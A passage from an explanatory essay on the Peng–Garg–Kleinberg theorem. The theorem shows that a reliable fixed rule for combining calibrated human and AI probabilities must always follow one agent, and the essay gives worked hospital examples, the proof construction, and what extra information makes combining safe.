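# The Peng–Garg–Kleinberg No Free Lunch Theorem for Human–AI Collaboration

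## What does the theorem say, and what does it assume?

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system judge the same case, and their judgements lead to one decision. For example, a doctor might put the probability that a patient is ill at 0.3, while an AI puts it at 0.8. The hospital has to decide from these two numbers whether to treat the patient. It hopes to be right more often than either the doctor or the AI would be alone, since each may notice something the other misses. Researchers call such an improvement complementarity.

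Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a limit on that hope. They assumed only that the doctor's and the AI's probabilities each match the real frequencies. Under that assumption, a fixed recipe for combining their probabilities can guarantee at least the weaker party's accuracy only if it follows the same party essentially every time.

### Definitions

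An agent is anyone or anything that gives a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. Write X for a case, Y for its outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and P(X) for the probability that the agent gives. The agent is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the outcome is yes in a share p:

Pr[Y = 1 | P(X) = p] = p, for every p that the agent ever gives.

Among all the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 0.3 probability of illness, 30% are ill. A doctor can be calibrated without examining anyone. If 40% of a hospital's patients are ill, giving every patient 0.4 is enough. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences in skill by defining calibration relative to a grouping of cases. A calibrated agent gives each case the average rate of its group. With only one group, the agent knows just the overall rate.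 As the groups become finer, the agent's predictions get closer to the best possible ones.

An agent working alone says yes when its probability is 0.5 or more and no when it is less. Peng and colleagues write this rounded answer as ⌊P(X)⌉. Accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly. Among the cases to which a calibrated agent gives some p above 0.5, the agent says yes and is right in a share p. Among those with p below 0.5, it says no and is right in a share 1 − p. In both cases the share is the larger of the two numbers, so over the whole population

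acc = E[max(P(X), 1 − P(X))].

A doctor who gives 0.9 to half the patients and 0.2 to the other half therefore has accuracy (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

A setting S = (D, P₁, …, Pₙ) consists of a distribution D of cases and their outcomes, and the calibrated agents P₁, …, Pₙ who judge those cases. A combination rule, which Peng and colleagues call a "collaboration strategy", is a fixed deterministic function C: [0,1]ⁿ → {0,1} that turns the agents' probabilities into a yes or a no.

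Three such rules are natural. The first averages the probabilities and rounds the result. If the doctor gives 0.3 and the AI gives 0.8, the average is 0.55, so the answer is yes. The second takes a majority vote of the agents' own answers. The third follows the more confident agent, whose probability is further from 0.5. In the example that is the AI, so the answer is again yes. Majority voting really needs three agents. With two, every disagreement is a tie, and always breaking ties in the doctor's favour is the same as always following the doctor.

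Rules like these can work very well. Suppose a hospital sees 80 heart patients and 80 lung patients, and 48 in each group are ill. The doctor is better with heart patients, and gives a 0.9 probability of illness to 50 of them (45 of them ill) and 0.1 to the other 30 (3 of them ill), but gives 0.6 to every lung patient. The AI does the same with the two groups swapped. Both are calibrated and have accuracy 0.75. The average of their predictions is either 0.75 or 0.35, which is on the same side of 0.5 as the prediction of whichever agent is better with that kind of patient. Averaging therefore achieves complementarity, with accuracy 0.9.

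Two more definitions complete the vocabulary. A rule is reliable if in every setting it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent:

acc_C(S) ≥ minᵢ accᵢ(S), for all settings S.

This is a modest requirement. A hospital that adopts a reliable rule is guaranteed only to do no worse than if it had always trusted the weaker agent.

A rule is non-collaborative if it always follows the same agent, except possibly when some agent reports exactly 0 or 1. In symbols, there is an agent k and a constant α, either 0 or 1, such that whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1,

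C(p₁, …, pₙ) = ⌊pₖ⌉ if pₖ ≠ ½, and C(p₁, …, pₙ) = α if pₖ = ½.

The constant α is the rule's answer when agent k reports exactly 1/2. Half of those cases are yes, so either constant answer is right half the time. The definition also lets a rule override agent k when another agent reports exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated agent is right when it is certain.

### The theorem and a common misstatement

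Theorem 1 states, "Every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative." Equivalently, suppose a rule sometimes departs from the doctor's answer and sometimes from the AI's, leaving aside ties at 0.5 and cases where either is certain. Then there is a setting in which the rule is less accurate than both the doctor and the AI, and the proof constructs one. Averaging scored 0.9 in the hospital above, but it must be less accurate than every agent in some other setting. So must following the more confident agent and taking a majority vote among three.

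Other researchers often describe the result as a statement about beating the better agent. For example, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, summarise it as showing that a combined prediction cannot be better than each agent's own except under restrictive conditions. Taken literally, this is false, because averaging beats both agents in the heart-and-lung hospital. A more charitable reading is that no rule is guaranteed to do as well as the better agent, which is true but much weaker than what Peng and colleagues proved. The confusion is understandable, since Peng and colleagues open their paper with the question of complementarity and then answer a question about the worst agent. Nalisnick and colleagues correctly state that no non-trivial deterministic rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the worse predictor.

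The weaker claim follows from the theorem. A rule that always did at least as well as the better agent would also do at least as well as the worse one, so it would be reliable, and by Theorem 1 it would have to follow one fixed agent. But such a rule does worse than the better agent whenever the better agent is the one it doesn't follow.

A two-point setting from the paper's proof shows how large the loss can be. It has two kinds of case and a small parameter ε, set here to 0.1. In a group of 100 patients, 10 are ill, and in a second group of 200, 180 are ill. The agent that the rule follows cannot tell the groups apart, so it gives everyone the overall probability of illness, 190/300 or about 0.63. It therefore calls everyone ill and is right about 190 patients. The other agent can tell the groups apart. It gives 0.1 to the first group and 0.9 to the second, and is right about 90 + 180 =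 270 patients. Both agents are calibrated and neither is ever certain. The rule's accuracy is about 63%, the same as that of the agent it follows, while the other agent's is 90%.

This rule is still reliable. The theorem goes beyond the weaker claim by ruling out a compromise. No fixed deterministic rule that draws on both agents can guarantee performance at least as good as the worse agent's, even if it gives up the chance of matching the better one.

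### What each assumption excludes

The theorem assumes that the outcome has only two possible values, so it does not cover a choice among five diagnoses. Peng and colleagues say that their result does not obviously extend to problems with more than two outcomes.

The theorem assumes that all errors count equally, so a missed cancer weighs as much as a needless biopsy. Few hospitals would accept that, and if the two errors had different weights, the right threshold would no longer be 0.5. Peng and colleagues leave other measures of error open, but they point out that squared error behaves differently. If the output is a probability and the penalty is its squared distance from the outcome, averaging the agents' predictions is never worse than using the worse agent, because the squared error of an average cannot exceed the average of the squared errors.

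The theorem assumes that the agents are exactly calibrated at every probability they give. Nalisnick and colleagues note that humans are typically poor at stating calibrated confidence. The theorem would still hold if badly calibrated agents were allowed as well, because they would only add settings in which the rule has to work, and a rule that fails with calibrated agents would still fail.

The theorem depends more on the assumption of determinism. If a hospital tossed a coin for each patient and followed the doctor on heads and the AI on tails, its expected accuracy would be halfway between theirs, about 0.77 in the two-point setting. That expected accuracy is never below the worse agent's, even though the hospital does not follow the same agent every time. Theorem 1 does not cover this procedure because it is random. Tossing a coin is still a poor way to achieve complementarity, since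 its expected accuracy never exceeds the better agent's.

The rule is also a single function, fixed in advance for every setting, and it receives only the reported numbers. It cannot use the patient's file or adjust as outcomes come in. Nobody can tailor it to the joint distribution, which is how often each pair of probabilities occurs with each outcome, or even to the report frequencies, which are how often each pair occurs regardless of outcome.

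Finally, the theorem does not restrict the population of cases or how the agents' judgements relate to each other. The doctor and the AI may use the same evidence or entirely different evidence, and their mistakes may coincide or offset one another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that restricting this relationship can help make a guarantee possible. In its model, the human and the AI each receive a noisy measurement of an unknown quantity, and the decision maker knows everything about how these vary except how closely the AI's measurement tracks the truth. If the decision maker can rule out a link weaker than some positive minimum, and can also rule out positively correlated errors, then some way of using both measurements guarantees a smaller squared error than the human's measurement alone. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the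 measure of error is different and the comparison is only with the human. The second condition is also not easy to meet, since Byun and Wilder found that the errors of humans and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks.

Theorem 1 doesn't restrict the population, so "sometimes worse" means only that there is some setting in which the rule does worse than both agents. The theorem doesn't estimate how common such settings are among real hospitals or courts, or how much worse the rule will do. The bad setting also depends on the rule. No setting is bad for every rule, because one available rule is to follow the agent that is better in that setting. But if a single rule has to be used in all settings, the agent it follows must be chosen without knowing which one is better.

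### The likeness to two older theorems

The phrase "no free lunch" comes from the study of search algorithms. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible optimisation problems, so an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on the rest. Peng and colleagues adopt the lesson that a guarantee needs some known structure in the problem. The structure must be known because, as Wolpert and Macready argued, it gives no reason to prefer one algorithm unless the choice of algorithm reflects it.

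The two results differ mathematically. Wolpert and Macready average over all problems and say that their theorems do not directly address worst-case comparisons, whereas Theorem 1 is entirely about the worst case. Their result also covers algorithms that make random choices, but Theorem 1 does not. They find that all algorithms perform equally on average, whereas under Theorem 1 following one agent is safe and nearly every other strategy is not.

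Peng and colleagues also mention that their theorem resembles Arrow's impossibility theorem in voting theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures turn individual rankings of some alternatives into one collective ranking. He required the procedure to handle any combination of rankings and to respect unanimous preferences. The collective ranking of any two alternatives also had to depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more alternatives, only dictatorships meet these requirements, meaning that the collective ranking always agrees with one person's strict preferences. A non-collaborative rule has much the same kind of dictator. Peng and colleagues end the comparison there, because Arrow's procedures take in ranked lists and theirs take in continuous probabilities. Another difference is that a diagnosis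 can be right or wrong, unlike a voter's ranking.

### Two slips in the paper

The published text contains two errors that can confuse a careful reader, and both were already in the version that Peng and colleagues released in November 2024. One is in Equation (1), which gives the accuracy of a classifier Ŷ as E|Ŷ(X) − Y|. This is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. The later formula, E[max(P, 1 − P)], is correct, and the proof uses accuracy in the ordinary sense.

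The other slip is at the start of the proof, which restates the theorem as saying that a rule is reliable if and only if it follows one agent k in the manner of the definition above. Only the "only if" direction holds. The definition places no condition on what a rule does when some agent is certain, so a rule could follow the doctor in all ordinary cases and contradict any agent who reports 0 or 1. If the doctor and the AI both report 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one, both agents have accuracy 1 and this rule has accuracy 0, although it meets the definition of non-collaborative. The slip does not affect Theorem 1 in its one-line form, which claims only that reliable rules are non-collaborative.

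## Why can a combination do worse than both agents?

Suppose a calibrated doctor gives 30 patients a 0.9 probability of illness. Calibration guarantees that 27 of the 30 are ill, but it doesn't determine how many are ill in a smaller group, such as the patients to whom the AI gives 0.4. That group might be exactly the three healthy patients. The right probability for them would then be 0, even though the doctor's 0.9 is correct on average over all 30. Whoever designs a combination rule has to choose its output for 0.9 and 0.4 without knowing how many of those patients are ill.

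Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, used this fact to tell real experts from impostors. If one expert puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30% for the same periods, the actual frequency in those periods cannot be both. At least one expert is wrong about them, even if each is calibrated overall. Feinberg and Stewart therefore proposed a stricter test called cross-calibration, which an agent passes only if its probabilities still match the frequencies once the other agents' reports are known. For an agent P and another agent Q, this means

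Pr[Y = 1 | P(X) = p, Q(X) = q] = p, for every pair (p, q) that occurs.

Ordinary calibration is weaker than cross-calibration. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, call it a marginal property because it concerns all the cases that receive the same report, taken together. If two agents were each cross-calibrated to the other, they would always give the same probability. So whenever calibrated agents differ, at least one of their probabilities is wrong for those cases, and we can't tell from calibration alone which one or by how much.

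Two calibrated agents can also agree on a forecast that is inaccurate. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters, shown here over 90 days. For the first 30 days, one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain and the other gives 2/3. For the next 30, both give 1/3, and for the last 30, they swap their original forecasts. It rains on 20 of the first 30 days, none of the middle 30 and 20 of the last 30. Each forecaster says 1/3 on 60 days, of which 20 are rainy, and 2/3 on 30 days, of which 20 are rainy, so both are calibrated. Yet it never rains on the days when both say 1/3.

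Only a report of exactly 0 or 1 guarantees that a calibrated agent is right whatever the other agent reports. Peng and colleagues point out that a report of 0.95 does not guarantee this.

### An example with 64 patients

The following table describes a setting with 64 patients, built by the method Peng and colleagues use in their proof. Group B is group A with the doctor and the AI swapped.

| Group | Patients | Condition | Doctor | AI | Average | Wrong when working alone |
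|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | healthy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | doctor |
| A | 27 | ill | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | nobody |
| A | 2 | ill | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | AI |
| B | 3 | healthy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | AI |
| B | 27 | ill | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | nobody |
| B | 2 | ill | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | doctor |

Both agents are calibrated. The doctor gives 30 patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 27 of them are. The doctor gives 5 patients a probability of 0.4, and 2 of them are ill. The remaining 29 get a probability of 1, and all of them are ill. The AI's figures are the same because the two groups mirror each other.

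Working alone, the doctor is wrong about the 3 healthy patients in group A and the 2 ill patients at the bottom of group B, and so gets 59 of 64 right. The AI also gets 59. Averaging their reports gets only 58, because every average in the table is above 0.5, so all the patients are called ill, including the 6 who are healthy. Following the more confident agent gives the same result, because the more confident report is 0.9 for the 6 healthy patients and 1 for all the others.

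Averaging gives the same answers as the doctor in group A. In group B, it correctly identifies the 2 ill patients whom the doctor would have missed but misjudges 3 healthy patients whom the doctor judged correctly, so it gets one fewer patient right overall. The same happens in group A when averaging is compared with the AI.

The combination's worse performance comes entirely from the patients for whom the agents report 0.9 and 0.4. The true probability of illness for these patients is 0, which is lower than both reports even though both agents are calibrated. The 0.9 is too high because it also covers 27 ill patients whom that agent cannot tell apart from the 3 healthy ones, and the 0.4 is too high because it also covers 2 ill patients. The average of the two reports is therefore also too high, and at 0.65 it is on the wrong side of 0.5.

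Ranjan and Gneiting, in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, unless all the weight is on one of them. This miscalibration makes averaging less accurate only when the average and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of 0.5. In the heart-and-lung hospital, the average was 0.75 for a group in which 90% of patients were ill. The average was uncalibrated, but both numbers were above 0.5, and averaging was more accurate than either agent.

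A loss of one patient in 64 is small, but it can be larger with other reports, such as 0.8 and 0.25 instead of 0.9 and 0.4. In this example, each group has 3 healthy patients who get both of these reports, 12 ill patients who get 0.8 and 1, and 1 ill patient who gets 1 and 0.25. Each agent classifies 28 of the 32 patients in the two groups correctly, while averaging and following the more confident agent each classify 26 correctly.

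### Turning one disagreement into a bad setting

In their proof, Peng and colleagues construct a setting like this for every rule that does not always follow the same agent. Let C be such a rule. For each agent k, C's decision must differ from k's on some list of reports (p₁, …, pₙ), since otherwise C would always follow k. Every report in the list is strictly between 0 and 1, and pₖ is not exactly ½. For example, if C is averaging and agent k is the AI, the list can be (0.9, 0.4), because the AI alone would classify the patient as healthy while averaging would classify the patient as ill.

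Lemma 8 turns this contradiction into a setting in which the rule is less accurate than agent k and no more accurate than any other agent. The setting has n + 1 kinds of case, numbered 0 to n. In cases of kind 0, the agents report exactly the chosen list, and the truth is the opposite of the rule's answer. In all other cases, the truth matches the rule's answer to the chosen list.

Agent i cannot tell kind 0 from kind i, so it gives both the same probability. It recognises all the other kinds perfectly and gives them a probability of 0 or 1. In group A, kind 0 consists of the 3 healthy patients. The doctor confuses them with the 27 ill patients, and the AI confuses them with the 2 ill patients.

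The sizes of the groups have to make every agent calibrated. Give kind 0 a weight of 1 and kind i a weight of wᵢ. If the rule's answer is yes, then kind 0 is all no and kind i is all yes, and the right weight is

wᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

Among the cases that agent i confuses, the share of yes is then wᵢ/(1 + wᵢ) = pᵢ, which is exactly what the agent reports. If the rule's answer is no, kind 0 is all yes and kind i is all no. The weight is then

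wᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ,

and the share of yes is 1/(1 + wᵢ), which again equals pᵢ. Dividing each weight by the total, W = 1 + w₁ + … + wₙ, turns the weights into shares of the population. For reports of 0.9 and 0.4 and an answer of yes, the weights are 1, 9 and 2/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 3, 27 and 2, the numbers in group A.

### Why the rule cannot win in that setting

The rule is wrong about every case of kind 0, so its error rate is at least 1/W even if it is right about all the other kinds.

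Agent i is right about every kind except possibly 0 and i. It gives those two kinds the same answer, and their true answers are opposite, so it is right about one of them and wrong about the other. There are two possibilities:

- Agent i agrees with the rule on kind 0. It is then wrong about kind 0 and right about kind i, so its error rate is exactly 1/W. The rule can equal this but cannot beat it.
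- Agent i disagrees with the rule on kind 0. It is then right about kind 0 and wrong about kind i, so its error rate is wᵢ/W. If the rule says yes, agent i's report must be below ½, which makes pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) less than 1. If the rule says no, the report must be ½ or more, which makes (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ at most 1. Either way the agent's error rate is no higher than the rule's, and it is strictly lower unless pᵢ is exactly ½.

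(The published proof writes x = 1 in this part of the argument where it means x = i.)

By assumption, agent k disagrees with the rule, and pₖ is not ½, so agent k is strictly more accurate than the rule. In group A, averaging and the doctor each get 29 of 32 right, and the AI gets 30.

The argument works against any rule because of how the truth in kind 0 is chosen. Suppose a hospital saw the 64-patient table and decided to answer "healthy" to reports of 0.9 and 0.4, in either order, and to follow whichever agent is certain in all other cases. That rule would be right about all 64 patients, but the construction would then produce a different population. In one half, 18 ill patients get 0.9 from the doctor and 0.4 from the AI, 2 healthy patients get 0.9 and 0, and 27 healthy patients get 0 and 0.4. The other half is the same with the agents exchanged. Both agents are calibrated again, since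 18 of 20 is 0.9 and 18 of 45 is 0.4. Each agent alone is right about 74 of the 94 patients, while the hospital's new rule is right about 58. Patients with reports of 0.9 and 0.4 were all healthy in the first population and are all ill in this one, and no rule that uses only the reports can tell the two populations apart.

### Mixing the settings

The theorem requires a setting in which the rule does worse than every agent. Lemma 8 does not yet prove this, because it only guarantees that the rule does worse than one agent in each setting. In group A, for example, averaging does worse than the AI but ties with the doctor.

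Proposition 6 shows that several settings can be pooled in any proportions, and that the accuracy of each agent and of the combination rule in the pool is the weighted average of its accuracies in the separate settings. Pooling also preserves calibration. If 40% of the patients given a prediction of 0.4 are ill in each setting, then 40% are ill in the pool.

Peng and colleagues build one setting for each agent and pool the settings in equal shares. The rule never does better than any agent in any setting, and it does strictly worse than agent k in the setting built for k, so on average it does strictly worse than every agent. This proves Proposition 7, that a reliable rule must follow one particular agent k whenever no agent is certain and k's report is not exactly ½.

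Groups A and B are two such settings, mixed half and half. Group A is built for the AI and group B for the doctor. Each agent scores 29 in one group and 30 in the other, for a total of 59, while averaging gets 29 in both, for a total of 58.

With three agents, the same method produces a case where majority voting does worse than every agent. The starting reports are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so the first agent says no and the majority says yes. The weights are 1, 2/3, 3/2 and 3/2, which become 6, 4, 9 and 9 patients when multiplied by 6. The first 6 patients are healthy and the other 22 are ill. The majority calls all 28 ill and gets 22 right. The second and third agents also get 22 right, and the first gets 24. Pooling three such groups, with a different agent reporting the 0.4 in each, gives 84 patients. Each agent gets 68 right, and the majority gets 66.

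### Reports of exactly one half

Proposition 7 leaves open what the rule does when agent k reports exactly ½. Proposition 9 shows that a reliable rule must always give the same answer in this situation, again leaving aside cases where some agent is certain. Suppose the rule said yes to one list of reports and no to another, although agent k reported ½ in both. Peng and colleagues construct a setting in which both answers are wrong. Since the correct answers differ and agent k gives the same answer to both lists, agent k is right about one of them and is therefore more accurate than the rule.

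Other agents might still do worse than the rule in that setting. To rule this out, Peng and colleagues mix a small share of that setting into the two-point setting described earlier, where the rule follows agent k and every other agent is more accurate. If the share is small enough, the other agents remain more accurate than the rule. Agent k, which was exactly as accurate as the rule in the two-point setting, is now slightly more accurate.

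### Does the proof depend on certainty?

The agents in these constructions are often certain, reporting probabilities of 0 or 1. Doctors are rarely that certain, and the theorem itself makes an exception for such reports, so one might hope that the bad settings would disappear if no agent ever reported 0 or 1.

The agents do not need to report exactly 1 for the combination to do worse than both. Peng and colleagues do not discuss this point, but it follows from their argument. The rule is less accurate than every agent by some fixed amount. If we replace each report of 1 with one slightly below 1, make a matching share of those patients healthy, and adjust the group sizes so that the other reports stay calibrated, every accuracy changes only slightly. A small enough change cannot close the gap. Treating the new reports differently does not help the rule, because the proof already allows it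 the best possible answers outside kind 0.

The change does not even have to be very small. Consider a population in which no report is above 0.9:

| Patients | Of whom ill | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The example can be extended with another 245 patients for whom the doctor's and the AI's predictions are swapped. Both agents are calibrated across all 490 patients. When either agent gives a probability of 0.8, 180 of 225 patients are ill, as are 18 of 45 at 0.4 and 198 of 220 at 0.9. Averaging the predictions and following the more confident agent both classify everyone as ill, so each method misdiagnoses 94 patients. The doctor and the AI each misdiagnose 85 on their own.

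## What further information makes combining safe?

Theorem 1 applies when the hospital knows only that both agents are calibrated. Extra information excludes some of the bad settings, so the hospital can choose a rule that suits the remaining settings.

### Calibration alone

Even without extra information, a hospital can do slightly better than following one agent if it follows the doctor by default and switches to the AI whenever the AI reports exactly 0 or 1. This rule is never less accurate than the doctor, because a calibrated AI is always right when it is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest this division of labour, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. In the 64-patient example, the doctor alone gets 59 right. The AI is certain about the 2 ill patients whom the doctor would have called healthy, so the override raises the total to 61.

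The rule stops being reliable if the AI may also override the doctor at 0.95. Suppose the AI gives 0.95 to 100 patients, of whom 95 are ill, and the doctor would call 5 of the 100 healthy. Those 5 may be exactly the healthy ones, in which case every override is a mistake. Overriding therefore adds at most 5 errors per 100 patients compared with following the doctor. The effect also depends on how often the AI and the doctor disagree. If the doctor called 12 of the 100 healthy, at least 7 of those 12 would be ill, and overriding would correct more errors than it introduced. But a rule fixed in advance for every setting cannot take the number of disagreements into account.

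The theorem also doesn't apply if the hospital tosses a coin to decide which agent to follow. The hospital's expected accuracy is then the average of the agents' accuracies. The proof works by contradicting the rule's fixed output for some list of reports, which a coin toss doesn't provide.

*A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) shows that following a randomly chosen agent can even be optimal. The agents are all equally good and answer only yes or no. The decision maker knows how good they are and how many said yes, but not how their answers are correlated. With enough agents, following one at random is the only optimal rule by three standards: the highest worst-case accuracy, the smallest shortfall from someone who knows the correlations, and the best ratio to that person's accuracy. An earlier version (2023) also works out the case of two agents.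 Following one at random still gives the highest worst-case accuracy, but the rule with the smallest shortfall is more complicated and depends on how good the agents are. A hospital that knows which of two agents is better should follow that one instead of tossing a coin.

Averaging becomes safe if the hospital only has to state a probability and is judged by squared error. In the 64-patient example, averaging has a mean squared error of 0.047, compared with 0.061 for each agent, although it leads to more wrong decisions. For a healthy patient with reports of 0.9 and 0.4, the average has a squared error of 0.42, while the report of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81.

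This guarantee is only relative to the worse agent. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a much stricter benchmark, the better of the two reports in each case. No average of the reports can beat this benchmark in a yes-or-no problem. If a patient is ill, the higher report is at least as close to the truth as any average, and if the patient is healthy, the lower report is.

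### Each agent's quality

Suppose the hospital also knows how often each agent gives each probability. Because the agents are calibrated, it can then calculate their accuracies with the formula E[max(P, 1 − P)] and follow the more accurate one. It cannot guarantee anything better without knowing how the agents' probabilities are correlated. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, proved that with two possible states and two possible actions, using the best source alone gives the highest payoff a decision maker can guarantee without that knowledge.

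In their example, a health agency has to decide which patients should get a new Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient, and no treatment is worth 0. Of the Covid patients, 90% have a cough and 50% have a fever. Of the flu patients, 50% have a cough and 10% have a fever. No study has examined the two symptoms together. Treating everyone with a cough is worth

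½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5

per patient, and treating everyone with a fever is worth

½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5.

Treating anyone who has either symptom can be better or worse than treating people with a cough, depending on how the symptoms overlap. If every Covid patient has at least one symptom and the flu patients with a fever all have a cough too, treating anyone with either symptom is worth 10. But if the Covid patients with a fever all have a cough and no flu patient has both symptoms, the agency then treats 90% of Covid patients and 60% of flu patients, which is worth only 7.5. Treating people with a cough is worth 8.5 in both cases.

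The proof uses the correlation that makes the sources least useful together. Any policy treats some share of the Covid patients and some share of the flu patients. Under this correlation, every pair of shares the agency can achieve using both symptoms is a mixture of pairs it can achieve using only one symptom. The payoff is a weighted sum of the two shares, so a mixture cannot be worth more than its best component.

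This standard differs from reliability in two ways. A reliable rule must work without knowing the agents' quality, while de Oliveira and colleagues let the decision maker choose a rule knowing each source's quality. They also judge a rule by its lowest payoff across all correlations, without comparing it with the agents in each setting. For the hospital, knowing each agent's quality raises the highest accuracy it can guarantee from the worse agent's to the better agent's.

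The result depends on there being only two actions. If the agency also has a treatment for flu, and the benefits of the two treatments add up, it can use cough to decide on the Covid treatment and fever to decide on the flu treatment. In the example, this guarantees 17, while using either symptom alone guarantees 15.

### Report frequencies

The hospital can do better still if it knows how often each pair of reports occurs, even if it is never told which of these patients were ill. In the 64-patient example, the doctor gives 0.9 to 30 patients, so 27 of them must be ill. The AI gives 27 of the 30 a probability of 1, so those 27 are the ill ones. The other 3, with reports of 0.9 and 0.4, must be healthy. The same reasoning works with the agents swapped, and the hospital can classify all 64 patients correctly.

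In the population of 94 patients described earlier, everyone with reports of 0.9 and 0.4 was ill. The hospital can work this out too. The doctor gives 0.9 to 20 patients, so 18 of them must be ill. The AI gives 2 of the 20 a probability of 0, so the other 18 must all be ill. In each population, the hospital can therefore tell which answer is right from the frequencies of the other pairs.

This can work even when neither agent is ever certain, as in the example with 490 patients. Suppose x of the 25 patients with 0.8 from the doctor and 0.4 from the AI were ill. Calibration then fixes the number of ill patients in other groups, one after another:

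- The AI's reports of 0.4 cover 18 ill patients, so 18 − x of the patients with 0.9 and 0.4 are ill.
- The doctor's reports of 0.9 cover 198 ill patients, so 180 + x of those with 0.9 and 0.8 are ill.
- The AI's reports of 0.8 cover 180 ill patients, so −x of those with 0.4 and 0.8 are ill.

A group cannot contain a negative number of ill patients, so x is 0. The 50 patients who get 0.8 from one agent and 0.4 from the other are all healthy. If the hospital calls them healthy and everyone else ill, it misdiagnoses 44 patients, compared with 85 for each agent and 94 for averaging.

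Guo and colleagues developed a general method of this kind. They treat the share of yes outcomes for each pair of reports as unknown, and write calibration as a set of linear equations in these shares. Many sets of shares may satisfy the equations, so the method chooses the decisions whose lowest payoff across those sets is highest. This guaranteed payoff is at least that of the best single agent, because following that agent is always an option. If the agents are slightly miscalibrated, with every reported probability within ε of the true frequency, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the guaranteed payoff is at most 4ε per case below the best agent's.

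The guarantee can also be higher than the best agent's payoff. In the earlier example, each weather forecaster alone is right on 2/3 of days. A decision maker who works out from the report frequencies that it never rains on the middle 30 days can be right on 70 of the 90 days, or 7/9. Guo and colleagues proved that a decision maker who starts without knowing the frequencies and sees only the forecasts can learn to match the guarantee on average, if each day's pair of forecasts is an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

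These results qualify Peng and colleagues' statement that data on predictions together with outcomes seem necessary for a guarantee. The hospital needs outcomes to check that the doctor and the AI are each calibrated, but it can check them separately, using different patients from the same population, so it does not need outcomes for patients whom both have judged.

But report frequencies sometimes add nothing. *Refinement as a Service* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with four equally common types of user who may click on an advertisement. The last two columns of this table show two sets of click rates, either of which would make both predictors calibrated.

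| Type | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Click rate, version I | Click rate, version II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0% | 40% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 80% | 40% |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 60% | 100% |

Predictor 1 is 70% accurate and predictor 2 is 60% accurate. In version I, the best answers are yes for B, C and D, and they are right for 75% of users. In version II, the same answers are right for only 55%, which is worse than either predictor. The report frequencies are identical in the two versions, so only data on outcomes can distinguish them. Without such data, the highest accuracy that can be guaranteed is 70%, by following predictor 1.

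### Independence

A hospital could instead assume something about how the agents' reports are related. The classic example is the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently and are each right with the same probability above 1/2, the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror. For example, if three jurors are each right 81% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. In the earlier example with 84 patients, the three agents were also right about 81% of the time, but their majority was right only 79% of the time because their errors were not independent.

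For agents who report probabilities, the usual assumption is conditional independence. Among ill patients, knowing the AI's report does not help anyone predict the doctor's, and the same is true among healthy patients. If the overall share of ill patients is q and the reports are p₁ and p₂, Bayes' rule gives

Pr[Y = 1 | p₁, p₂] = (1 − q)p₁p₂ / [(1 − q)p₁p₂ + q(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

With reports of 0.3 and 0.8 and an overall rate of 40%, the probability of illness is 0.72.

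Guo and colleagues show that this assumption can be more useful than report frequencies. In their example, a correct yes is worth 3, a correct no is worth 1, and errors are worth nothing. A decision maker who knows only the report frequencies can guarantee an average payoff of 23/14 (about 1.64), no more than the better forecaster achieves alone. One who can also use the formula gets 5/3 (about 1.67).

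The formula can reduce accuracy if the agents are not independent. Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same scan and always give the same probability of illness. They give 0.6 to 100 patients and 0.9 to another 200, and both are calibrated, so 80% of the 300 patients are ill. The formula combines two reports of 0.6 into a probability of 0.36, because it counts twice the evidence from the scan that lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The hospital would then call these 100 patients healthy and diagnose 220 of the 300 patients correctly, while either agent alone would diagnose 240 correctly.

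Peng and colleagues note that nobody can generally ensure that a human and an AI make independent predictions, and the two often have the same evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that when the human and the model share their evidence, a combination method that assumes conditional independence can distort the probabilities of an already optimal model. They also tested the method on 28,997 human classifications of images, varying the model's calibration, and the best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. But the best-calibrated model did produce the best combination in an experiment with skin lesions, in which the model used the image and a simulated human used only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion.

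### Records of outcomes

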